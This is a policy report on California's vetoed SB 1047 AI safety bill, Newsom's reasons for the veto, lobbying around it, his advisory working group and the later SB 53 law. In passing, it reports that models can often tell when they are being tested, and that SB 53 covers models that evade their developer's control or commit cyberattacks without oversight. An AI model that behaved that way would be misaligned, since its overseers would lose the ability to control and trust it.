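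Calvin lists the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division" among the August amendments. Chau replied in From the New World that the Division had been "eliminated in name only", and Ball thought it survived "in all but name". Each side had a point. The Division no longer received developers' certifications, and the fixed $10 million minimum kept the state from extending the rules to small fine-tuning projects, a possibility that had worried Ng. But the Division's three most important tasks went to the Government Operations Agency under the enlarged Board of Frontier Models, and one of them, advising auditors, became a power to write binding rules. Ball expected the safety guidance to become binding in practice too, because a company that ignored it would look careless in court.

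Newsom did not criticise the Board. He mentioned it only in his summary of the bill, as "a state entity" that would oversee the development of large models. He would have appointed five of its nine members, so he had less reason than Ball or Chau to fear it.

The complaint that the bill's duties were vague held up better. Ng asked what would happen if a developer adopted safeguards that seemed reasonable today, but years later, after opinion about AI had changed, an aggressive prosecutor persuaded a jury that they were not. He reported that a senior lawyer in the California government had studied the bill and found it hard to understand. Ball argued that the bill demanded compliance with safety standards "that simply do not exist".

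Opponents often exaggerated this complaint by claiming that developers would have to prove their models safe in every possible use. Brookings called this claim a misrepresentation, because the bill had required "reasonable assurance" and stated that the phrase did not mean certainty. In August, Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care", a standard courts have interpreted for centuries. Brookings thought the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more predictable in court. The amendments also let developers settle the details of their tests before release instead of before training, which partly addressed Ball's original complaint that nobody can foresee all of a model's capabilities before training it. They did not resolve Ng's worry about a later jury.

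Newsom did not call the bill vague, but he wrote that the strategies for dealing with catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving" and that regulation had to keep pace. Ball made a similar point, that the standards did not exist yet, but he concluded that the state should not enforce them, whereas Newsom concluded that it needed a more adaptable law.

### Startups

Ball was right in February that the bill could apply to startups, because its clauses on benchmarks and similar capability also covered cheap models. Chau cited the benchmark clause when he warned that SB 1047 would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups".

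The June amendments replaced those clauses with the $100 million floor. Zvi quoted a rough estimate from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips. The cost floor would therefore soon determine which models the bill covered, and Zvi thought the claim that it covered small businesses no longer made sense. Brookings called that claim potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of all and quoted examples from Li, the industry group Chamber of Progress and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The newsletters' early articles were accurate about the text they discussed, but people kept repeating their conclusion after the text changed.

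Chau also thought startups that build on other companies' models would have fewer to choose from, because large developers would hesitate to release their models. This part of his argument did not depend on the threshold. The burden is indirect and harder to measure, and no exemption for startups could have removed it.

### One state deciding for the country

Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI models but leave them free to regulate most uses. They gave three reasons, the last of which they considered the most fundamental. A state with a $60 billion budget deficit and no access to classified intelligence would struggle to staff a regulator of AI development. A patchwork of state laws would not suit products that companies distribute nationally over the internet. And most Americans cannot vote in California, where most of the leading laboratories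 are, so a California law would impose one state's view of acceptable risk on everyone.

On the podcast *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Rozenshtein distinguished SB 1047 from California's car emissions rules, which also affect the whole country. California can say how much an emissions standard would reduce smog in Los Angeles, he argued, whereas a pandemic caused with the help of AI would not be a particularly Californian problem. He thought Congress should handle AI safety, even if that meant delay or no safety law at all, but he did not claim that SB 1047 was unconstitutional.

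The law professor David Rubenstein answered that California has a stake because the companies are there and the damage could happen there. He also argued that when people in a country disagree about AI, different state laws might satisfy more of them than one national compromise. Rozenshtein replied that the worldwide attention to SB 1047 showed how much of its effect would fall outside California.

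In Ball's view, the August amendments strengthened this objection. They required the Board to include experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which he took as a sign that the work belonged to the federal government. He also worried that developers who had tested models with federal agencies might have to give classified information to the state. Ball and Chau later drafted a federal bill to override state laws like SB 1047, and Chau announced it in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

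| Newsletter objection | Change by September 2024 | Brookings' finding | Newsom's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for other people's misuse | Narrowed to harm the model caused or materially enabled | Not listed as a misrepresentation | Not mentioned |
| Threat to open-weight models | Narrowed, but removable safeguards remained a legal risk | Shutdown claim ambiguous | Not mentioned |
| Perjury | Removed | Misrepresented | Not mentioned |
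| Regulator with open-ended powers | Division abolished, main tasks moved elsewhere | Not assessed | Board described without criticism |
| Vague standards | "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" | Claims that developers had to prove safety misrepresented the bill | Not called vague, though Newsom noted that safety methods were still changing |
| Burden on startups | Direct duties removed by the cost floors | Misrepresented | Only a general line about innovation |
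| One state regulating the country | Unchanged | Not assessed | Rejected |

### The line about innovation

Newsom came closest to the complaints about startups and open weights in his remark about curtailing innovation. He also closed by writing that the state should not unnecessarily thwart the technology's promise. Ng and Chau would have agreed with both remarks, but the remarks are so general that almost any opponent of almost any regulation would agree with them too.

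The newsletter critics described how the bill would reduce innovation, for example by making Meta afraid to publish its model weights. In his remark about innovation, Newsom named no company, no kind of developer and no clause of the bill that would cause the loss. This report does not count his remark as an adopted argument, because he did not identify a defect to compare with theirs.

Ball would say that the loss of inventions that never get made is always hard to specify. On the podcast, he argued that people rarely consider such losses in regulatory debates, and asked whether Americans would accept cancer cures arriving 20 years late. The question is fair, but he made up the 20-year figure and gave no evidence that SB 1047 would cause any delay.

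### Where Newsom sided with Wiener

Newsom contradicted the critics more directly on whether the state should act at all. He wrote "I agree with the author" and, in the same sentence, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. Ball had written in August that "public policy should react to known facts", and that the opinion of a leading researcher like Geoffrey Hinton was a kind of evidence but nowhere near enough.

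Ball did allow that AI might become dangerous enough to justify a law, and that the amended SB 1047 would then be among the lightest ways to deal with it, but he thought AI had not yet reached that point. Newsom, by contrast, already believed that "safety protocols must be adopted". SB 1047 would have required such protocols, so Zvi found it hard to see how someone with that belief could think the bill was bad. Newsom could reply that he wanted protocols built on better science, but the bill let developers choose their own tests, so they could have adopted better methods as scientists developed them.

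Newsom rejected the view, shared by Chau and Ball, that there was no problem to solve. Chau had called the supporters' fears "baseless, non-empirical concerns". Ball had concluded in August that the bill was "not about fixing some manifest problem in the world", and suspected that it was about making legislators feel important. Newsom, by contrast, called the bill "well-intentioned".

The clearest conflict was over federalism. Newsom rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Ball and Rozenshtein believed that states should stay out of model safety even if Congress did nothing. Ball argued in *The Hill* that it was reasonable to read Congress's inaction as a decision. The Senate's bipartisan plan for AI had given priority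 to existing laws, and neither presidential candidate was campaigning for rules on models.

However, Congress's inaction is poor evidence that it made a decision. Rubenstein pointed out that Congress had tried for about a decade to pass a general privacy law, which he thought around 75 percent of Americans would support, and had failed partly because its members could not agree whether to override state laws. States had filled the gap. Newsom likewise treated the lack of a federal AI law as a reason for California to act.

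Newsom was closer to Ball and Rozenshtein on the kind of rules he preferred. They were content for states to regulate many uses of AI, such as in hiring or customer service, and he had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how AI is used. But they wanted to leave some matters to Washington, most clearly biological and nuclear weapons, while he expressly claimed a role for the state in national security.

The argument has continued since. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal proposal yet on frontier AI safety, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws.

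### How much silence shows

The absence of an argument from Newsom's veto letter doesn't show that it had no influence on him. A veto letter need not list every reason, and he was writing for the legislature, the AI companies and the public. He may have cared about open-weight models but left them out because a governor looks better objecting that a bill protects the public too little than that it burdens Meta.

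The omission of open-weight models from the letter is still some evidence that they did not matter to Newsom's decision. How strong it is depends on how freely a governor gives his reasons, as some invented figures show. Suppose Newsom would have mentioned open-weight models half the time if they had mattered, and one time in ten if they had not. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after reading the letter, put the chance that they mattered at about 36 percent. If he would have mentioned them only one time in five even when they mattered, that chance is about 47 percent, and the omission is almost no evidence.

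Newsom's silence about perjury means even less, because the bill no longer contained that clause. His statements about acting before a catastrophe and about California's role are much stronger evidence of what he was willing to defend in public, since he could have vetoed the bill without making either. They committed him to supporting some other law, and Ball and Chau would have been pleased if he had left them out.

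## Why Newsom vetoed the bill: the evidence beyond his message

Newsom's letter did not mention open-source AI, but he had raised the subject twelve days earlier. On 17 September 2024, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, interviewed him on stage at Dreamforce, the company's conference in San Francisco. During the interview, Newsom signed several bills against election deepfakes, which he admitted was a bit of a "stunt".

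### The "chilling effect" remarks

*California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a San Francisco Chronicle report republished by Government Technology, reports that Newsom was mindful of "the chilling effect" that legislation could have on the open-source community. "I'm processing that," he added. He said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and that many people had feelings about it, though he didn't know whether many of them had read it.

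Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quoted Newsom on California's lead in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He thought that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly hurt the state's competitiveness. He was also weighing which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, a distinction that eight House Democrats had drawn in their letter to him a month earlier.

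| Subject | Newsom on 17 September | Newsom's letter of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Worried about a "chilling effect" | Not mentioned |
| Scope | Other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical" | The bill covers only the largest models |
| Competitiveness | California dominates AI and could lose its lead | California has 32 of the 50 leading companies; one general remark about innovation |
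| Evidence | Which risks are demonstrable and which hypothetical? | The bill lacks an empirical trajectory analysis, but there is a problem to solve |

The two entries on scope don't strictly contradict each other. A bill against deepfakes in election advertising targets a narrow harm, however many companies it covers. But on 17 September Newsom expressed the same worries as Andrew Ng, Timothy B. Lee and Dean Ball, and a governor who worried mainly about open-source developers would hardly want a law that covered smaller models.

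Newsom came close to adopting the critics' argument on open source. He named the same defect, and "chilling effect" implies roughly their reason, that developers would hold back for fear of the law, but he did not mention liability or any clause of the bill. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that the potential loss of large open-weight models "seems to have influenced Newsom's thinking", a reasonable inference from his Dreamforce remark. The previous section's calculation about the letter's silence started from even odds that open-weight models had mattered to Newsom. With the same invented figures, someone who started at 80 percent because of that remark would still put the chance at about 69 percent after reading the letter.

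Newsom's phrase "chilling effect" can't be traced to a newsletter. An *Open Letter* asking him to veto the bill was already collecting signatures the day before he spoke. It warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment. But lawyers have used the phrase for decades.

People who followed the bill took the remarks as a sign of a veto. Zvi noted that the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 percent to 20 percent that day, and Ball thought the outcome was obvious from then on. Technology shares hardly moved on 17 September or on the Monday after the veto. Zvi concluded that the bill could not have been a substantial threat to AI in general, because a large slowdown in AI progress would have hurt Nvidia, whose chips the industry depends on.

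This test can rule out only a large effect. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 2 percent, a 26-point fall in its chances should have raised the share price by about half a percent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. The test also can't cover most startups that build on open models, because they have no publicly traded shares.

### Who pressed him

Newsom described his deliberations in an interview at the conference, published in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He had watched two leaders in the field, unnamed in the article, argue backstage about whether he should sign. He said SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill whose fate depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. He may have been half joking, but the remark would be odd from a governor who already thought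 the bill rested on the wrong principle.

The AI companies mostly opposed the bill. According to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign it, arguing that regulation should be left to the federal government and that businesses might leave California. Meta held events to rally San Francisco startups. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that sum covered dozens of other policies. Anthropic neither explicitly supported nor opposed the final bill in its letter to Newsom, although it wanted the state to adopt some framework.

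Trade groups also wrote to Newsom. In a letter of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies agreed that regulation to promote AI safety was critical, but complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability". Neither description fits the bill Newsom received, which required reasonable care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* reported that a European Union official, Gerard de Graaf, had called the bill essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's, and treated this as a reason to reject it. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported that the industry group Chamber of Progress had released an AI-generated rock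 song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down".

Some investors had personal connections to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired as a lobbyist, and Ron Conway, an investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several other technology figures had each given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Kinney's hiring is better evidence of pressure over this bill than the donations, which were made years earlier.

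Nancy Pelosi had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in August. Newsom also called it "well-intentioned", but politicians say that about many bills they oppose. Fortune (2024) mentioned a possible personal motive for Pelosi, since Wiener had been eyeing her House seat and might have had to run against her daughter Christine. Zvi noted speculation that powerful people did not want to give Wiener a big win, but said outsiders could not know.

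The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of leading AI companies, some 180 artists and several large unions among its supporters, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, appealed to Newsom in Fortune (2024). Polls also showed public support for the bill. Opponents had suspected the AI Policy Institute, which ran several of the polls, of asking loaded questions, so the institute worked with Ball on a more neutral wording. With that wording, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, almost the same as before. Zvi accepted that most voters had not thought much about the subject, which would have made a veto less politically risky for Newsom.

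Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento lacked the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects, and that they might have erred on the side of caution after hearing so many people in the industry call it dangerous. *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reported that observers saw lobbying and opposition from Congress as key factors. These are outsiders' judgements. Newsom's remark about the last person on the call is the closest to inside testimony, and it is compatible with both explanations.

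### Fei-Fei Li's objections and her appointment

Of the bill's opponents, Li has the best-documented connection to Newsom. In her 6 August *Fortune* article, *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She said its "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on open models that someone might delete, and students and academics would lose access to the models they study. She also called the threshold "arbitrary" and objected that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. She ended by offering to work with Wiener on a better law.

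Newsom's letter does not address her first three complaints. He shared her dislike of a threshold based on cost and computing, but for a different reason. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but feared that it would cover them if public investment in AI grew to match private investment. Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous small models. They were closer on harms, since both thought the bill overlooked those that arise from particular uses of AI.

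Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, replied to Li in his newsletter that developers did not have to predict every use, only take reasonable safeguards against a few extreme harms. He added that companies had already promised much of this at the White House and in Seoul. He was right that the bill did not require developers to predict every use. Li's warning about deleted models was doubtful even when she made it, because the June amendments had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, apart from one ambiguous clause that Wiener clarified later in August.

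Li also ran an AI startup, World Labs, which Brice reported had raised $230 million. A commentary in *The Guardian*, republished by the bill's co-sponsor Encode, pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had backed the company and that Li had not disclosed this in her article. Her article does not mention World Labs, and *Fortune*'s author note describes her only as a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI". The bill would probably not have applied to World Labs soon, because the computing for a single covered model would have cost more than two-fifths of the money the company had raised. But *Fortune*'s readers would have wanted to know that her investor was leading the campaign against the bill.

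On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named three people who would "help lead" the state's work on guardrails for generative AI. Besides Li, they were Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. Their work would focus on "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models", nearly the same words Newsom used in his letter to describe what SB 1047 lacked. Whoever drafted the two documents evidently had both in mind. The advisers may have suggested the objection, or the governor's staff may have decided on it first and then set up a group to answer it.

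Newsom's link to Li's institute predated the bill. The announcement describes a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley that began after his executive order of September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng later thanked Li and her institute as people "who connected with politicians", but did not name the politicians. Li had a much clearer route to the governor's office than any newsletter did, but this evidence does not show what she told him about the bill.

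Zvi took Li's role as an indication that Andreessen Horowitz "did get to Newsom in the end". That is hard to reconcile with the other two appointments, Cuéllar and Chayes. Cuéllar's organisation, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), had that month published an analysis presenting both Li's objection and Wiener's reply that amendments had limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer". In their statements for the announcement, Chayes spoke of "grave harms" and Cuéllar of "real risks".

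### Whether Newsom's office used the newsletters

Reporting on Newsom's deliberations in the Los Angeles Times, Bloomberg and the Chronicle does not mention any newsletter. Newsom described calls and an argument he had watched in person. His staff could still have read Ball or Ng, as people working on AI policy often did, and journalists would have had little reason to ask about it.

Several kinds of evidence could settle whether Hyperdimensional influenced the veto. State agencies usually write the governor an enrolled bill report, a memo advising him whether to sign. A citation of Hyperdimensional in one of these would be strong evidence, as would a meeting with Ball in an official's calendar or an account by a staff member who worked on the letter. An email forwarding a post would show that someone had read it, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Outsiders may have trouble getting such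 emails because California's public records law exempts correspondence to and from the governor's office.

The letter also contains none of the errors that Brookings warned Newsom about two days earlier. He did not claim that founders could go to prison, that developers had to guarantee safety, or that the bill covered small startups. This counts against the idea that a misleading campaign simply deceived him about the text, though he may have believed some of these claims earlier in the month.

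### Pretext or conviction

Zvi, the journalist Kelsey Piper and Transformer all thought Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext. Their best argument is that he probably wouldn't have signed the same bill even if it had covered small models too. Zvi thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill, and Piper wrote that he would have vetoed "that one too".

The way Newsom handled the bill also supports them. Michael Cohen, whom Zvi quoted, observed that the governor could have told Wiener at any point that the bill did not go far enough. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, says that he would have welcomed the criticism "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". Newsom did sometimes negotiate over bills he disliked. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he vetoed a bill requiring human operators in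 driverless trucks, and said in that veto message that he had offered amendments that the other side did not accept.

The evidence for his real reason is weaker. Piper said Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists", but her post gives no details. Transformer cited the donors, Kinney's job and Newsom's presidential ambitions. These show that opponents had access to him, but he had similar ties to the industry throughout his career and still signed bills it opposed. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which restricts "addictive feeds" for minors, over the objections of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google.

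Zvi offered worry about the industry, successful lobbying and ambition as possible motives, and did not choose between them. Newsom had told a conference audience about the first. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* claims that industry insiders could not openly say they disliked liability, so they made other arguments. But Li and the California Chamber of Commerce both complained about liability in writing.

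Ball believed at least part of the letter. In Hyperdimensional, he quoted the passages in which Newsom promised "proactive guardrails" and defended a California-only approach, and he pointed to the 17 AI bills the governor had just signed. He expected California to remain the center of the American debate over AI for at least a year. Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce support Ball's reading, because Newsom told a technology industry audience that he felt "a deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI, which they were less interested in hearing than his praise of innovation.

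Ball was less trusting about the timing, and suspected that Newsom had announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that few people would notice. When Samuel Hammond asked why he was so cynical, Ball answered that politicians behave tactically. Hammond retorted that Ball apparently thought it cynical to take Newsom's call for an industry-wide bill at face value, but not to suppose that he had timed a veto around a football game. Ball's two views are compatible, because a governor can sincerely want more regulation and also want a veto to get little attention.

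Alan Rozenshtein found the letter "extremely puzzling", because Newsom praised innovation and then criticised the bill in ways that implied more regulation. On his and his colleagues' podcast, he suggested the bill's merits, politics and Newsom's national ambitions as possible explanations, but said he had no idea which was right. He also credited Zvi's post with helping him see the incoherence, so their readings are not independent. Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, took the letter more literally. It suggested that Newsom objected to using model size at all and to the bill's neglect of high-risk settings, and that "it's too weak" was not his actual reason.

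Newsom may have believed what he wrote in his veto message but vetoed the bill for other reasons. He could easily have thought training cost was a poor measure of danger, yet rejected the bill because he feared for California's industry and open-source developers. His remarks on 17 September are a better guide to his motives because he did not yet have a decision to defend. They are still imperfect, since he was speaking at a technology conference to a host who is godfather to his eldest child. But he would have had little reason to mention open source in particular unless someone had persuaded him that it mattered.

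### "We won!"

Ng began his letter to developers with "We won!" He quoted Newsom's criticism that the bill lacked an analysis of AI's trajectory as support for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction". He did not quote the passages in which Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He thanked the investors Martin Casado, Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha, Garry Tan of Y Combinator, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. He did not name the other three newsletter critics, but said there were far too many people to list.

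Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute". In a statement carried by Axios, OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, but did not list catastrophic risk, the subject of the bill.

The main Newsom quotation in Brian Chau's From the New World is the line about "empirical evidence and science". In it, Newsom first says that a California-only approach, which Chau opposed, "may well be warranted". Chau then returned to liability, which Newsom had not mentioned, and compared the bill to punishing a car maker because a customer had mounted a machine gun on a car.

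Ball was the least triumphant of the critics. He warned that anyone who got their news only from X would think Newsom had given up on regulating AI, when Newsom had promised to regulate it more.

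## What Newsom asked for and signed after the veto

Newsom signed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, vetoed a strict bill on children's chatbots two weeks later, and signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. These decisions test the reasons in his SB 1047 veto letter better than anything he said in 2024. For example, if he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, he should have hesitated over another law with the same limit.

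### The working group

The three advisers Newsom named on the day of the veto, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, led a group of scholars called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) said they were not arguing for or against any particular bill.

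Some of the working group's writers had already taken positions on AI policy. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had worked with Li and others on the article on evidence-based AI policy that Casper and his co-authors criticised. Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment, another member of the writing group, had joined Kohler nine days after the veto in urging lawmakers to preserve SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach. The working group took the same phrase as its motto.

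The outside experts who reviewed the draft included both supporters and opponents of SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig had supported the bill in a letter to Newsom, while Brian Chau had listed Ion Stoica of Berkeley among its opponents. None of the four newsletter critics is on the published lists of authors and reviewers. The group received more than 60 comments on its draft but did not name the commenters, so any of the four could have sent one.

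### Whether the group supplied the missing analysis

The working group mostly drew on existing research. Its main source on AI itself was the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and 96 experts worked on. It also used companies' published safety tests and the history of other industries. For example, the group concluded from the tobacco and oil industries that outsiders need to check what companies say about their own products. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies were more open than tobacco companies had been, and that most of the historical cases were policy successes. The group acknowledged that AI companies might have different motives.

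The evidence about AI had changed since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and other researchers found that models can often tell when someone is testing them. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy said the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even in the three months since its draft. Newsom had therefore seen a stronger case for regulation by the time SB 53 reached him than he had in 2024.

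If Newsom meant a forecast by the "empirical trajectory analysis" he had said SB 1047 lacked, the group still did not produce one. It did not track successive models on the same dangerous tasks and extrapolate the results. It reported that the computing used to train leading models was growing about fourfold each year, and that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with partial evidence for each view. Newsom could not have used a forecast that left all three possibilities open to determine whether SB 1047 was premature.

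When Newsom signed SB 53, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, called the group's work "an empirical, science-based analysis of the capabilities and attendant risks of frontier models". In its announcement a year earlier, the office had promised much the same thing but called it a "trajectory analysis". The change may mean nothing, though the later description is more accurate.

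The group did argue that lawmakers need not wait for harm before acting. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm, and that good evidence includes modelling, simulation and comparison with past cases. This settled an ambiguity in Newsom's letter, which had asked for both a forecast and "demonstrable" risks. It also contradicted Dean Ball's view that public policy should react to known facts. The group recommended policies that generate evidence, and cited Casper and his co-authors in support, despite their earlier criticism.

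### What the group recommended

On compute thresholds, the group agreed with Newsom that training compute is a poor measure of danger. It gave several reasons, some of which the newsletters had also raised. Developers were getting more out of the same amount of compute, they were using more compute when models answer questions, and distillation made compute harder to count. Training compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model.

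However, the group still saw a use for compute thresholds. Because a developer can estimate compute in advance, a law based on it can impose duties during training, which a law based on test results could hardly do. The group advised against using compute alone and said that such thresholds may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who need closer attention. The final report was more critical of relying on compute alone than the March draft, although comments on that draft were divided.

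The group considered thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees, generally undesirable. It argued that small organisations can build influential and risky models, citing DeepSeek, and that an employee threshold could cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. But it acknowledged that a limit on headcount or revenue could make sense if the purpose was to protect startups.

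Most of the remaining recommendations concerned information. A 2024 index Bommasani had helped compile gave major developers average scores of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. The group wanted developers to publish more about their safety and security practices and their tests before release. Because developers can disclose only what they know, it also wanted outsiders to test the models. Companies' terms of service often forbid such research, so the group proposed legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith.

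For harm that occurs after release, the group recommended a reporting system like those for aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The group suggested defining incidents narrowly at first so that trivial reports would not obscure serious ones. It also noted that most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. An employee who reported that a company had broken its own safety policy might have no protection, so the group suggested that legislators consider covering more kinds of disclosure, and possibly contractors too.

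The group interpreted Newsom's request as mainly about frontier models and left most questions about particular uses of AI out of its scope. This fits poorly with Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored how AI is used. He could have asked for a study of AI in hospitals or hiring, but the advisers he chose understood him to want one about the same models SB 1047 covered.

### What SB 53 requires

Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, also authored SB 53. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reported that Wiener's office changed the bill to align it with the working group's recommendations. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), close to the 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

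The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold but also set a minimum cost of $100 million. SB 53 has no minimum cost, so cheaper computing will not take models out of the law. Instead, most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

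Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures unreleased model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

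Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. This is useful because a company may use its most capable model internally long before releasing it.

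Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees who work on the most serious safety risks may report a substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, even if the company has broken no law. SB 1047 would have protected far more people, including contractors and unpaid advisers.

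Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. SB 1047 would have allowed ten times as much for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million, but only where there was actual or imminent harm. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a startup that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

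### What the legislature dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 neither requires developers to take reasonable care nor bans the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. A company could publish an assessment that its new model might well cause a catastrophe, release the model anyway, and still comply with SB 53 if its framework allowed the release, though ordinary negligence law would still apply. The legislature mentioned "due care" only in the bill's introductory findings, where it wrote that collective safety would depend in part on developers exercising it.

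The law also omits the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits, the executives' compliance statements and the checks on customers of large computing clusters. It creates no Board of Frontier Models, and no agency can change the compute threshold. The Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes each year. The law keeps CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, but only as a plan that depends on funding.

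| Objection in Newsom's letter | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| It covered only the largest models | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, general-purpose models only, with most duties limited to companies earning over $500 million |
| It ignored risky settings, critical decisions and sensitive data | No such test | No such test, though developers must publish a model's intended uses |
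| It applied stringent standards even to basic functions | Testing, safeguards, audits and liability, whatever the model's function | Publication and reporting, whatever the model's function |
| It lacked an empirical trajectory analysis | No study by the state behind it | Findings that cite the working group's report, and duties that produce new evidence |

### Whether SB 53 undercuts the size objection

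SB 53 is even narrower than SB 1047 in the respect Newsom criticised most. He had warned about "smaller, specialized models", and SB 53 excludes specialised models of any size, because a frontier model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general output. Neither bill would cover the $2 million biology model in the earlier example. If it cost $200 million to train, SB 1047 would have covered it, but SB 53 probably would not.

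In his 2024 veto letter, Newsom worried that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) praised a law with that limit for giving people "greater confidence that frontier AI models are responsibly developed and deployed". The message did not mention smaller models.

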